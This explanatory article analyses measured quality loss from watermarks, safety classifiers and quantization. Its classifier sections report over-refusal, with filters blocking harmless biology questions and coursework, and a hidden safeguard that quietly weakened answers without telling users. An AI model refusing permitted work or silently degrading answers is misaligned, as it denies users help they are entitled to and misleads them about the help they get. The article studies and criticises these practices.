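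The strongest evidence on SynthID-Text itself comes from a medical study, *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026). It tested five watermarks on 18 models, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two medical benchmarks. For most combinations of watermark and model, accuracy stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the unwatermarked model, so an ordinary benchmark would have detected no loss. The researchers then used another AI model, validated against physicians' judgments, to look for errors in the reasoning behind each answer.

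With SynthID-Text in a distortionary setting, the share of Phi-4-14B's responses that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%, while accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. On MedGemma-4B, SynthID-Text barely changed this share but added 12.6 invented medical terms and 24.3 misused ones per 100 questions. Watermarked answers in the study included a nonexistent drug, "pentaprazole", instead of pantoprazole, and "plutonium channels" where the unwatermarked answer correctly had potassium channels. A grader who checks only the chosen letter would miss such errors, as would many patients who rate answers with a thumbs-up.

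These results don't show that the watermark in Gemini or Claude does the same. The researchers made each watermark strong enough that at least 99% of marked answers could be detected with a 1% false alarm rate, and the Phi-4 figures come from the setting that gives up non-distortion to make detection easier. DipMark, a distortion-free design, was the least damaging of the five, but with one fixed key it still significantly increased the share of Phi-4's correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning. Rieff and colleagues note that the distortion-free guarantee is an average over keys and assumes that no two contexts produce the same seed.

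The researchers also tested models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Watermarking that reasoning made outputs up to 69% longer and worsened the reasoning. Watermarking only the final answer, which is the part users normally see and copy, avoided both problems.

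## Anthropic's safety classifiers and the harmless requests they block

Unlike a watermark, which is supposed to leave every answer as good as it was, a safety filter is supposed to block some answers, and ordinary users are worse off when it blocks a harmless one. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that a new filter had raised refusals on its chat website by 0.38 percentage points. It said the rise was not statistically significant, but the rise was almost certainly real. In 2026, Anthropic put much broader filters on a newer model. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but an outside tester found that they blocked every high-school biology question in a small sample.

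### How a classifier screens requests and answers

A safety classifier is an AI model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it, updating its score with every token. Software cuts the answer off if that score passes a threshold. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

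A classifier's threshold largely determines how many harmless requests it blocks. An early prototype, which the team tuned for security above all, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. For the next version, the team first set limits on false alarms, including a rise of at most 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The team then chose the thresholds that blocked as many harmful requests as possible within those limits.

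### Nineteen conversations in 5,000

The improved version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tried it on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro users, and the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, reports that the rise was not statistically significant. At the same rate, a million conversations would include 3,800 extra refusals.

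The paper charts the refusal rates with and without the classifiers, but its text gives only the difference. Anthropic calculated a separate error bar for each rate, as if the two rates came from different samples. If it judged significance the same way, the model without the classifiers must have refused at least 0.8% of conversations. The width of the confidence interval depends on this baseline rate, and with a lower one, a rise of 0.38 points would have been significant.

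| Refusal rate without classifiers | 95% interval for the rise, treating the samples as separate |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.05 to +0.81 points |
| 2% | −0.19 to +0.95 points |
| 5% | −0.49 to +1.25 points |

With a baseline of 2%, such a comparison can reliably detect only a rise of about 0.8 percentage points or more. Detecting a rise of 0.38 points would take about 22,000 conversations per version.

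But both versions faced the same 5,000 conversations, and calculating separate error bars ignores that. Suppose the classifiers judged the unguarded model's own answers, as they did in the team's smaller test on chemistry questions. They could then only add refusals to those the model had already made. The result would be 19 new blocks and none removed, and the baseline would no longer matter. The 95% interval would run from 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, or from 2,300 to 5,900 conversations in a million.

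If the model instead wrote new answers for each version, it might by chance have answered a few requests it had refused before. The rise would still be significant unless at least 38 conversations had changed from a refusal to an answer.

The test also checked whether the filter changed the refusal rate, but a rise could be known in advance. A filter that only blocks cannot turn a refusal into an answer, so it can hardly lower the rate. It would leave the rate unchanged only if it never blocked anything the model would have answered, and then there would be little reason to install it. (A company might let the model itself refuse less once a filter is in place, but that is another intervention, and this test kept the model the same.) The company needs to know whether the rise is small enough to accept. On the paired interval, this filter would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of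 0.6 percentage points and fail one with a margin of 0.5.

The rise was also much larger for people who ask about chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry-related queries that Sharma and colleagues took from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly nine times the 0.38-point rise for general traffic. If each block is independent of the others, someone who asks 20 such questions has a 50% chance of losing at least one answer to the classifiers. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for graduate students. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security, so part of the problem seems to be that small classifiers don't model advanced chemistry well enough to identify harmless questions.

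### Running a filter without acting on it

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor with two stages. The first stage checks the model's internal activations on all traffic, using very little computing power, and passes about 5.5% of that traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one uses only a little more computing power and doesn't by itself block the user's request.

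Anthropic used a shadow deployment to measure the false alarms that remained. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it ran the new filter on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded the filter's decisions without acting on them. The filter flagged 0.05% of queries, which would be 50,000 a day on a service that handles 100 million daily requests.

A shadow deployment suits this problem well because the company can measure how often the filter fires on all its traffic without making anyone's answer worse. A million requests with a flag rate of 0.05% produce about 500 flags, enough to put the true rate between 0.046% and 0.054%. The company can also run two filters on the same requests and review only the requests on which they disagree. But a shadow deployment can't show how people react to a block, because everyone still gets an answer. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the question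 and set off the filter again, or may give up and go elsewhere.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% as significantly lower than the 0.38% from 2025. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because a filter that flags 0.05% of conversations would flag two or three in a sample of 5,000, not 19. But the 0.05% includes requests that the model would have refused anyway, while the 0.38 percentage points are refusals on top of the model's own. Correcting for this difference would lower the new filter's rate further.

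Other differences give, or may give, the new filter an unfair advantage. The older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one a share of queries. If every conversation contained five queries and the filter flagged only one query in each conversation it blocked, 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.08% of queries. The traffic also came from different periods and went to different models, and a filter has fewer opportunities for false alarms on a service with more programming and less chemistry. The settings differed too. The 2025 team allowed false alarms on up to 5% of single-question WildChat conversations, whereas Cunningham and colleagues tuned their earlier classifiers to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat.

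Their paper includes a fairer comparison, with a rebuilt version of the older two-classifier design that refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refused about a third less than that, rather than seven-eighths less. Two intermediate designs refused only 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed much more computing power. The rates come from different weeks, so the one-third figure is rough. The new system mainly improved security and reduced the computing power needed, while refusals stayed at about the level its predecessors had reached.

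### Fable 5 and the biology students

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, with much broader classifiers. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a rival on its answers. In the company's apps, a flagged request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 would, for the time being, fall back for most requests related to biology and chemistry.

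An anonymous outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how both statements can be true. The tester took the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and sent each question separately to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while the classifiers on Fable 5 blocked 43.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 | 95% interval for the true rate |
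| --- | --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 | 0–22% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 | 0–22% |

One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes. Another asked how long muscles take to restore their stores of phosphocreatine after intense exercise.

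The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many biology subjects the tester included. The differences between subjects are much more informative. The classifiers blocked 43 of 60 questions in biology, chemistry and medicine and none of the 60 in the other four subjects, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. The tester also concludes that the classifiers block high-school biology more often than virology, but they blocked 15 of 15 questions in the first and 11 of 15 in the second, a difference with a p-value of about 0.10. The questions were the first 15 in each list rather than a random sample, and the classifiers may have changed since the test.

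These blocks have little effect on the company's average. Suppose 5% of sessions include a question about biology or chemistry, and three-quarters of those sessions trigger a fallback. Fewer than 4% of all sessions would then have a fallback, so the company could truthfully say that more than 95% have none, even though a student revising for a biology exam would get one in most sessions.

Anthropic chose the pattern that the tester calls a "mis-fire". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through, and the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model. The post also says that a new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say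 how much more often.

How much a fallback harms the user depends on the question and the product, so a count of fallbacks alone would not measure the harm. Opus 4.8 can explain natural selection well, so a student who gets its answer has probably lost nothing. A researcher with a hard problem loses Fable 5's extra ability, which may be why they chose it. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API) may get no answer at all. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, the API by default blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, and developers have to switch on the fallback themselves. The outside tester, working through the coding tool Claude Code, also got error messages instead of substitute answers, and warns that one such error can halt a larger automated job.

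On 7 August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the model launched "with almost all biology queries blocked". Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly reach Fable 5.

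An 85% cut leaves 15 of every 100 earlier fallbacks, and these affect a narrower group of users. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist may have seen no fewer fallbacks in August, even though the average fell sharply. By then the substitute was a newer model, Claude Opus 5, so each remaining fallback may also have reduced quality less than before, which a count of fallbacks doesn't measure. Fewer fallbacks also don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, since a filter that let everything through would cause no fallbacks but would miss every harmful request. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research biology (dual-use research can serve both good and harmful ends). Outsiders could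 cheaply check whether the new version blocks fewer harmless requests by sending it the same 120 exam questions.

### What users could see

Anthropic did not hide the biology fallbacks, and its launch announcement promised to tell users about every fallback. However, the company hid a different safeguard, aimed at people using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original system card on this safeguard at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fortune (2026) also reported that the card described it as "not visible to the user".

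Under the hidden safeguard, Fable 5 still answered requests itself instead of passing them to a fallback, but it answered less effectively. The card's original text, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi, lists altered prompts, activation steering and light retraining as possible methods. By its estimate, the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

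After a public outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The revised system card records the change under 11 June, two days after launch. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company said it had originally hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, and it expected "very few false positives".

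Outsiders would have had great difficulty checking that expectation. They could only have compared the quality of the weakened answers with that of the unweakened model's, which the public didn't have. Visible blocks are easier to check because anyone can count them, as the anonymous tester did with 120 questions. Even Anthropic could not have found the effect of the weakened answers in its general ratings. If none of the affected answers got a thumbs-up, detecting the fall in the overall thumbs-up rate from 70% would still take about 76 million ratings per arm.

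The effect on the affected organizations could have been large. If they sent as much traffic as the average organization, 0.03% of all traffic spread over 0.1% of organizations would be 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times as much, it would be 3%. An engineer whose harmless project was affected might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at this kind of work, or blamed their own instructions. Someone who thinks this has no reason to report a false positive, so Anthropic also loses one of its main ways of learning about mistakes.

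Even visible fallbacks can distort measurements of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the website deeplearning.ai, reports that Claude Code noted the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. The API returned refusals for the same questions. Suppose that the classifiers flag a tenth of a benchmark's questions, and that Fable 5 would get 90% of these right and Opus 4.8 80%. Then the fallback lowers the total score by one point and the refusals lower it by nine, although the model and the classifiers are the same. For the result to be usable, evaluators have to report the flagged questions separately.

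### Who decides that a request was harmless

Logs record how many requests a filter flagged. To count how many it wrongly blocked, someone has to label each flagged request as harmful or harmless, and there are several ways to get these labels.

The easiest way to estimate a filter's false positives is to assume that all ordinary traffic is harmless. Sharma and colleagues come close to this by calling the rise in refusals on Claude.ai a rise in false positives. The assumption causes little error for a filter that blocks 0.38% of conversations, because presumably far fewer than 0.38% of users ask about chemical weapons. It is less safe for a filter that flags 0.05% of traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches them all, a fifth of its flags are correct.

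A question from a school biology test is harmless whoever asks it, so nobody has to label each question, and the outside test of Fable 5 is easy to interpret. But few people send multiple-choice questions to a chatbot, and the block rate on real biology requests may be different.

An AI model can label real traffic cheaply. Sharma and colleagues used one to pick out the chemistry queries from WildChat, but they asked it whether a user was requesting chemistry information, not whether the request was safe. Some of the 3.4% that the classifiers blocked may therefore have been unsafe. A labelling model may also make the same mistakes as the classifier, especially if both learned from similar examples. Human experts can label advanced chemistry more accurately, if the company keeps the conversations and lets the experts read them. Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and says one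 reason is to find false positives.

User complaints can help identify harmless requests that a filter blocked, because users know best what they intended. But people with bad intentions can complain too, and many honest users rephrase the question or leave instead of complaining.

Experts can also disagree about a label when they agree on every fact. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited use to benign use. Breaking into a company's network to test its defences is "high-risk dual use", and Anthropic intends to block it even though security professionals do it every day. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed, and the text may not show either. Scanning public systems is "low-risk dual use", which Anthropic mostly doesn't consider very worrying but still blocks much of the time. The company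 calls a block a likely false positive only for benign uses, such as debugging.

Suppose a filter flags 100 requests. Five come from criminals, 35 from professionals doing high-risk work with permission, 40 from people doing low-risk work, and 20 from people debugging their own code. The filter made 20 mistakes by the company's narrowest definition, 60 if the low-risk work also counts, and 95 from the users' point of view. All three counts are defensible, so a published false-positive rate is hard to interpret without its definition of a false positive.

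Once a company has settled on a definition, labelling takes little work. Reviewers need to read only flagged requests, and a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of mistakes to within five percentage points. If they read random traffic instead, at a flag rate of 0.05%, they would have to read about 800,000 requests to find 400 flagged ones. Estimating how many harmful requests the filter misses is much harder, because reviewers have to look for them among the unflagged requests.

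A random sample of 400 flagged requests would still come mostly from the subjects that produce the most flags. To find out how often the filter wrongly flags nurses or chemistry students, reviewers would have to sample each subject separately, and the company would have to divide the mistakes in each subject by the number of harmless requests in that subject instead of by all its traffic.

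## Quantized models compared question by question

Anthropic's 2025 filter test ran both versions on the same 5,000 conversations but calculated the error bars as if the conversations were different. Researchers who compare a quantized model with its original often make the same mistake, or report two benchmark scores without error bars. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (February 2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon applied a statistical test from 1947 to quantized versions of open models. They found a 0.79 percentage point fall in accuracy that ordinary error bars would have left in doubt.

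### What quantization rounds

A language model contains billions of numbers called weights, which are usually stored in a 16-bit format after training. In that format, eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts this to about 4 gigabytes, but a 4-bit number can have only 16 values.

To make the most of those few values, the software splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7. With 4 bits, the software can divide the range from −0.7 to 0.7 into steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.2315. If the group also contains a weight of 7, the 4-bit steps grow to 1 and the weight of 0.234 becomes zero. Several quantization methods exist mainly to limit the damage from such outliers.

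Software can also quantize activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token, to speed up the arithmetic. And it can quantize the attention cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new one. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and storing it in 8 bits lets a server hold conversations twice as long, or twice as many of them.

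Some recent models use low precision from the start. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with many of their weights in 4 bits, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly in 8 bits. Such models may have no 16-bit original to compare with.

### Different answers from the same model

Even without quantization, computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 would round to 1,010.

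The order of addition can depend on how busy a chatbot's server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up long sums. The same question can therefore get a different answer at a busy hour, even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most probable token and should in theory give the same answer every time.

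The rounding differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. On one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. The team also tested a small reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, varied with a standard deviation of nine percentage points, or nearly three problems. Its accuracy did not vary when it ran with 32-bit arithmetic.

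Engineers can also fix the order of the additions, though the model then runs more slowly. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 repeats of a test produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and only one in the deterministic mode. But most services and published evaluations run without fixing the order, so some of the differences between a quantized model and its original are not caused by quantization.

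### Counting only the questions that changed

Kübler and colleagues gave 25,282 questions from six benchmarks to Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They ran the model once in its original 16-bit form and once with the attention cache and the attention calculation in 8 bits. Every question falls into one of four cells.

| | Original right | Original wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
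| **8-bit cache right** | 9,487 | 1,042 |
| **8-bit cache wrong** | 1,241 | 13,512 |

The original answered 9,487 + 1,241 questions correctly, or 42.43%. The version with the 8-bit cache answered 9,487 + 1,042 correctly, or 41.65%. The 9,487 questions that both versions got right cancel out when we subtract, so the drop is (1,241 − 1,042)/25,282, or 0.79 percentage points. This drop comes entirely from the flips, the questions that only one version got right. There were 2,283 flips, or 9.03% of all questions.

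Two versions have the same true accuracy only if losses (right answers that become wrong) are as probable as gains (wrong answers that become right). So if the 8-bit cache does no harm, each flip is like the toss of a fair coin, and we expect 1,141.5 losses in 2,283 flips, with a standard deviation of √2,283/2, or about 24. The actual count of 1,241 is more than four standard deviations higher. If the cache did no harm, the probability of at least that many losses (the p-value) would be 0.000017.

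The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the original version of this test in 1947. It responds to a difference in either direction. Kübler and colleagues want to detect degradation, so they count only an excess of losses as evidence. They also calculate the probability exactly instead of using McNemar's approximation.

The same table gives the standard error of the drop. Score each question 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 if nothing changed, so that the drop is the average score. If losses and gains are equally likely, the variance of one question's score is simply the flip rate f, and the standard error over N questions is

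√(f/N)

With f = 0.0903 and N = 25,282, this is 0.19 percentage points. An analyst who treats the two accuracies as independent would use √(2p(1−p)/N), the formula for two separate groups of users, and get 0.44 points. The drop is 4.2 standard errors by the correct calculation and only 1.8 by the other. In an ordinary two-sided test, 1.8 standard errors give a p-value of 0.07, and the analyst would report no significant difference. (A one-sided test would give 0.04, so the drop would just count as significant, but it would look like a borderline case instead of a near certainty.)

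The wrong standard error is more than twice the correct one because it includes variation that affects both versions equally. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them stays about the same.

### Which versions got worse

To see how many flips occur without any harm, Kübler and colleagues made four changes to the 8-billion model that in theory should have had no effect. They reran the same command, switched to other software, used one graphics processor (GPU) instead of eight, and used an older type of GPU. These changes flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers, with no sign of a loss. On the rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model writes out a solution to each problem, so one different word near the start can change everything after it. No answer flipped on the four multiple-choice benchmarks,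 where the software only compares the probabilities of the options.

The table shows some of these harmless changes alongside quantized versions of three models. The p-values come from adding up the flips across all benchmarks.

| Model and change | Flips | Losses | Gains | Drop (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, rerun | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, older GPUs | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
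| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Mistral Small 24B, 4-bit weights | 10.6% | 1,454 | 1,235 | 0.87 | 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit floating point | 3.2% | 346 | 306 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 4.2% | 485 | 362 | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
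| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 4.2% | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

All three models with 4-bit weights failed the test. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model isn't in the table because its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%, which the team attributes to a probable bug in vLLM, the software that ran it. A spot check with other software found a much smaller drop, which suggests that a quantized model can fail because of the software that runs it.

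The paper's abstract says that drops as small as 0.3% can be "confidently attributed to actual degradations". The evidence for this comes from the 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit cache, and it is weaker than "confidently" suggests. The p-value is 0.025, and the team tested 12 quantized versions. Even if all 12 had been harmless, at least one would have had nearly an even chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. The evidence is much stronger for the 0.61-point drop on the same model with 8-bit integers.

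The versions that passed may still be slightly worse. For the 70-billion-parameter model in 8-bit floating point, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.05 points to a loss of 0.44. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the same kind of format, it runs from a gain of 0.41 to a loss of 0.32. Both would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points but fail one with a margin of 0.3.

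Kübler and colleagues took most of these quantized models from *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024), which had called 8-bit floating point "essentially lossless". The new tests are compatible with that. The 2024 paper also reported "consistently low" losses for 4-bit weights, comparable to the 1–3% per task it found for 8-bit integers. A drop of 1.73 points fits this description but is also, beyond any reasonable doubt, a degradation, and whether it is acceptable depends on how much the company saves by quantizing.

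### Combining six benchmarks

The 8-bit cache affected the six benchmarks differently. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 2.0 points on MATH, 0.7 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU school and university test) and 0.3 on a set of reasoning puzzles. Its scores on graduate-level science and instruction following did not drop, and it gained half a point on stories that require several steps of deduction. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for reaching a single decision from such mixed results.

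The pooled test adds up all the losses and all the gains, as if the six benchmarks were one. It works best when a change does a little harm everywhere. Each question has the same weight, so MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, makes up nearly half of the result. Gains on one benchmark can also offset a loss on another.

The max-drop test works best when only one benchmark suffers. For each benchmark, it subtracts gains from losses and divides the result by the square root of the number of flips, which gives the excess of losses in standard errors. The test uses the largest of these values. The worst of six results usually looks bad even by chance, so the software simulates fair coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times and counts how often the worst simulated result is at least as bad as the real one.

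Fisher's method is a compromise between the pooled test and the max-drop test. It calculates a p-value for each benchmark and sums −2 ln p across benchmarks. If there is no degradation, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Several moderately small p-values can push the sum past the threshold, and so can a single tiny one. In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was the most powerful when every benchmark got slightly worse, and the max-drop test was when only one did. Fisher's method came between them in both cases.

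For the 8-bit cache, the p-values were 0.00002 (pooled), 0.0009 (max drop) and 0.0004 (Fisher). The 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations had 577 losses and 549 gains in total, so its pooled p-value was 0.21. But it had 17 losses and only 4 gains on the graduate-level science questions, so the other two tests gave p-values of about 0.01.

Kübler and colleagues flag a version if any of the three p-values is below 5%, and by this rule the 8-bit weights fail as well. The rule also makes false alarms more frequent. In theory it could flag up to 15% of harmless changes, though the rate in the simulations was lower. Because this alarm is based on only 21 flips, it would be sensible to test the model on more science questions next.

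### The questions needed for a 0.2-point drop

For a one-sided test with a 5% significance level and 80% power, the required number of questions is

N ≈ 6.2f/δ²

where f is the flip rate and δ is the drop. The 6.2 is (1.64 + 0.84)², by the same reasoning as for an A/B test but with a one-sided threshold of 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. If 4% of answers flip, finding a drop of 0.2 percentage points takes 6.2 × 0.04/0.002², or about 62,000 questions. That is more than twice as many as the six benchmarks contain together. If the two versions answered different questions and scored around 50%, each would need about 770,000.

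Harmless flips make small drops in quality harder to detect. If the flip rate were 9% instead of 4%, finding the same 0.2-point drop would take about 140,000 questions. A company can therefore detect smaller drops with the same benchmark by fixing the order of the additions during the test, as long as this doesn't hide a fault that only occurs in normal operation.

A comparison can also leave out questions that hardly ever flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8-billion-parameter model ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness in its word choice, and 5,604 of the 12,032 questions had the same result every time. Removing these questions cut the benchmark nearly in half but kept 86% of the flips that 4-bit weights caused and 89% of those that the 8-bit cache caused. The score drops by more percentage points on the shortened benchmark, because the removed questions would have diluted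 the drop, so the scores are no longer comparable with published ones.

Repeating the same questions helps less than adding new ones. OpenAI's evaluation of its gpt-oss models runs every question 24 times, but the 24 answers to a question aren't independent, so they can't be counted as answers to 24 separate questions. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the 24 results for each question. They then randomly swap the two versions' averages on some of the questions, recalculate the difference, and repeat this 100,000 times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. This method also works for scores that aren't just right or wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, it gave a p-value of 0.00001 for the 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights. Converting each score to a pass or fail first raised the p-value to 0.04.

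### Whether flips are a harm in themselves

Two years earlier, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft had argued in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They tested six ways of quantizing models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. A quantized model is meant to replace the original without users noticing, so they proposed judging it by its distance from the original, with the flip rate as a simple measure of that distance.

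Dutta and colleagues also explained why the gains nearly match the losses. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. But the model is usually less certain of its wrong answers, with a smaller gap between its two most probable options, so a little noise changes them more often. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of right answers changed and 13.2% of wrong ones did. If the model had 60 right answers out of 100, it would lose three of them. Of the 40 wrong answers, about five would change, and nearly two of these would become right if they moved to another option at random. They found that the actual share is usually higher than one in three, which brings gains and losses closer together.

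They offered two kinds of evidence that flips matter to users. GPT-4 graded the models' free-form answers to 80 two-part questions out of ten, and the 70-billion-parameter model's average fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23 under all six methods. They also read the answers. When asked to start every sentence with an A, the 4-bit model capitalised the second word of each sentence. When asked what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases, it gave a wrong answer and invented physics to justify it.

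This evidence is suggestive but weak. On the same test, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.35 under one 8-bit method, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could explain a good part of the 70-billion-parameter model's decline. The six declines also don't confirm each other, because all six are measured against the same baseline score. If that score was high by chance, every quantized version would look worse. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the reading was subjective and that flips are only a warning.

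Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur without a loss of quality. A 5% limit, taken from Dutta and colleagues' discussion, would reject the 8-billion-parameter model in 8-bit floating point, which had 8.7% flips and no detectable loss. It would accept the 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit integers, which had 4.2% flips and a clear loss. They are right that the flip rate alone can't show degradation. They also point out that an accuracy difference of up to two points isn't necessarily negligible, and that the paired test can detect it with enough questions.

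But their test covers only what the benchmark scores. If a quantized model picks the right option as often as before but explains it worse, the test won't detect the loss. A flip caused by quantization can also be permanent, so everyone who asks the same question may get the same wrong answer, as with a fixed watermarking key. The flips that Kübler and colleagues saw on reruns vary with the order of the additions, so they don't keep affecting the same question.

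Later work has mostly confirmed that distance from the original model and quality are different things. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model, measuring how far each version's word probabilities had moved from the original's. Across all 28, versions that had moved further tended to score lower. Among the 17 closest to the original, distance still predicted how many answers flipped, with a correlation of 0.94, but its correlation with the overall score was zero. With only 17 versions, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. The researchers also have an interest in the result, because they work at ByteShape, a company whose own quantized model was in the comparison.

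Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, side with Dutta and colleagues. In one of their examples, they tested Teuken-7B, a European model, on 1,838 questions about everyday physics. With 4-bit weights, its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%, which they call negligible, but 4.84% of answers flipped and its word probabilities changed greatly. With that flip rate and so few questions, however, the 95% interval for the drop runs from a gain of about 0.8 points to a loss of about 1.2, so the benchmark may be missing a real loss because it is too short. Tests that compare whole output distributions can detect much smaller changes, but Qamar and colleagues accept that these tests don't establish that the answers are worse.

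### Long documents, other languages and long reasoning

Most benchmarks consist of short questions in English with short answers. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on long inputs, some as long as a novel, and on longer written answers. Two 8-bit methods lost less than one percentage point on average. Three 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, and the losses grew with the length of the text.

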